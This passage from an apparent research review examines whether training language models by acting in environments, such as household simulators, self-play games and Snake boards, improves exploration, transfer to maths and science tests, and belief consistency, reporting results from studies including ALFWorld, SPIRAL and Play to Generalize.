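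*Theory of Space* (2026) found the opposite in a task where models had to learn the layout of several rooms. Models did worse when they explored for themselves than when they read observations collected by a simple program that explored systematically, and the gap was larger in larger environments. GPT-5.2 tended to go straight to any new door, often leaving the current room partly unexplored. This suggests that choosing its own evidence helps a model only if it chooses well. The result fits Sin and colleagues' finding that training taught agents to wait for more evidence but not to look in more informative places.

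In *Evaluating Inquiry Learning in LLM-Based Agents* (2026), agents that explored more systematically didn't necessarily do better at the task. The paper suggests that some agents repeat a pattern of exploration without working out the rule behind the results.

Acting helps more clearly when the alternative is waiting for something informative to happen. *Actively Obtaining Environmental Feedback for Autonomous Action Evaluation Without Predefined Measurements* (2026) had a 70-billion-parameter DeepSeek model work out which factor caused an effect. The number of queries it needed varied much less when it could change the factors itself (standard deviation 1.4) than when they changed at random (4.1). But the two versions saw different evidence, so the result shows that better evidence helps, not that choosing the evidence does.

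In *Human Adults and LLMs as Scientists* (2026), people had to identify which objects produced an effect in combination. Those who ran their own tests had an average accuracy of 0.69, compared with 0.45 for those who only watched. A third group proposed tests but saw the results of someone else's, and averaged only 0.12. Proposing tests wasn't enough, and the mismatched results may also have misled this group, much as training on mismatched observations made a model's predictions worse in Che and colleagues' audit.

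Unlike these studies, *Prior Action Control Causally Alters Language-Model Plasticity* (2026) changes a model's weights. It uses two copies of a model that play a simple game by answering A or B. Both copies receive the same rewards in the same order, but only one copy's rewards depend on its answers. A second experiment also fixes the answers in advance, so the copies differ only in whether the rewards depend on those answers. The paper concludes that earlier control over rewards changes how a model learns later. It studies the speed of learning rather than belief, but researchers could use the same design to test whether control makes beliefs more consistent.

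### From households to other tasks

Researchers compared interactive training with training on fixed recordings before chatbots became common. Shridhar, Yuan and colleagues (2020) created *ALFWorld*, the household game that many later studies use. They trained one agent to imitate recordings of an expert, and trained another by letting it act and having the expert show what to do in the situations it reached. Both agents had the same expert and the same number of episodes.

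The interactive agent completed 40% of tasks in familiar rooms and 37% in new ones, compared with 10% and 9% for the other agent. Part of this advantage came from searching for alternative commands whenever one failed. Without this search, it completed 19% and 22%, still about twice the other agent's rates.

The interactive agent learned what to do after making mistakes, which are rare in an expert's recordings. It never learned from rewards, because reinforcement learning failed when the agent was too unlikely to produce a valid command at random. The experiment also doesn't show that acting was necessary, since a third agent could have learned the same things from a record of the interactive agent's mistakes and the expert's corrections. These were small agents built for the game, and the researchers measured their success, not the consistency of their beliefs.

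In *Language Models Meet World Models*, Xiang, Tao and colleagues (2023) tested whether experience in a simulated home would help a language model with other tasks. One program planned household activities, and others wandered around moving objects at random. The researchers turned the records into exercises, which included planning a chore, counting the objects in a place, and tracing where an object had been. They fine-tuned four language models with 1.3 to 13 billion parameters on these exercises, but the models never acted in the home themselves.

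Performance rose by an average of 64% over 18 tasks, some of which the models hadn't trained on. The 64% is presumably a relative gain, since the planning score rose from 34 to 51. In one case, counting accuracy rose from 30% to 67%, but counting was one of the training exercises. The researchers also limited changes to weights that mattered for ordinary text, and the model's predictions of such text got only slightly worse. A model can therefore learn to keep track of objects from a record of a persistent environment, as the text view predicts, at least when the training includes questions about where the objects are.

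### From games to exams

Games have produced gains on subjects that look much less like the training. Liu, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *SPIRAL*, trained models to play tic-tac-toe, a simple form of poker and a negotiation game against copies of themselves. They then tested the models on eight sets of questions, mostly in maths but also in science and other subjects. For comparison, they trained other copies to imitate 25,000 games played by a stronger model. These are the average scores:

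| Model | Before training | After imitating games | After playing games |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B-Base | 34.0% | 39.7% | 44.5% |
| Qwen3-8B-Base | 39.5% | 46.1% | 49.6% |
| Octothinker-8B-Base | 25.8% | 27.0% | 33.8% |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 23.9% | 25.0% | 25.9% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 60.4% | 58.3% | 61.8% |

Playing games helped more than imitating them in every case, which favours the interaction view, although the models imitated another model's games rather than their own. The gains were large only for base models. The two models that had already been trained further improved by 2.0 and 1.4 points, so part of the base models' gains may have come from learning things that ordinary fine-tuning also teaches.

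Results on a dice game left out of training support this. The 4-billion-parameter base model won 0.2% of its games against Gemini 2.0 Flash. After training on tic-tac-toe alone, it won 97.6%, the same as the standard instruction-tuned version. Tic-tac-toe involves no dice, so the model had probably learned something basic, such as how to give a valid move. But this can't be the only effect, because the model trained on poker won 92% of its dice games against the models trained on the other two games. It had apparently learned something more specific about chance.

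Liu and colleagues also used another model to look for ways of reasoning that might carry over from games to maths. Working through separate cases appeared in about 72% of late games and 71% of maths solutions. Calculating expected values appeared in 78% of games but only 28% of maths solutions, perhaps because fewer maths problems call for it. Since expected values depend on probabilities, training on poker could conceivably improve a model's calibration, but the researchers measured only accuracy on the questions, not confidence.

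Xie, Ma and colleagues (2025), in *Play to Generalize*, trained Qwen2.5-VL-7B, which takes images as well as text, on two visual tasks. In one, it looked at a board from the game Snake and named the best and worst next moves. In the other, it judged how far an object had been rotated. The gains varied greatly between subjects:

| Test | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic about 3D scenes | 54.9% | 81.7% |
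| Geometry | 44.8% | 57.1% |
| Maths with images | 47.7% | 50.6% |
| College-level questions in several subjects | 45.7% | 47.7% |
| General vision | 72.4% | 72.2% |

The model trained on boards from Snake games that another program had played, rather than by playing whole games itself as the paper's title suggests. Its answers didn't affect the next board, so the training was neither persistent nor experimentable. The gains depended on the reward. Training on Snake raised the average over the scene, geometry and maths tests from 49.1% to 62.3%, but training with random labels raised it only to 49.4%. Fine-tuning on the same data without reinforcement learning lowered it to 47.2%.

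### Local rules or general skill

If environment training has only narrow effects on a model's beliefs, one reason may be that much of what a model learns in an environment is true only there. The belief that a box can be lifted only when the door is shut is useful in MiniGrid but false in an ordinary house. The gains from visual tasks also depended partly on the task. Snake, which takes place on a grid, helped most with questions about coordinates and algebraic expressions, while judging rotations helped most with angles and lengths. A model trained in many environments might learn more general lessons, because a rule that holds in only one of them would fail in the others.

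Higher scores in another subject don't show that a model's beliefs about that subject have changed. Playing games raised Qwen3-4B-Base's score on a set of difficult science questions from 31% to 40%. The games contain no physics or chemistry, so the model must have become better at using what it already knew, or at giving its answers in the right form. The model could still contradict itself when someone rewords a question.

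Studies that measured beliefs on unfamiliar material found that improvements carried over to it but were usually smaller. Damani and colleagues' results on calibration and the BeliefTrack results on belief revision both fit this pattern, but neither study's models acted in an environment.

The household and game studies measured success or accuracy, not agreement among beliefs, so they can't show whether environment training makes beliefs about other subjects more consistent. Xiang and colleagues had much of what they needed for one test of consistency. Their models learned to count the objects in a room and to trace where each object had gone, but the researchers treated these as separate tasks. If they had asked both questions about the same events, they could have checked whether the model's count of the objects matched the locations it gave for them.
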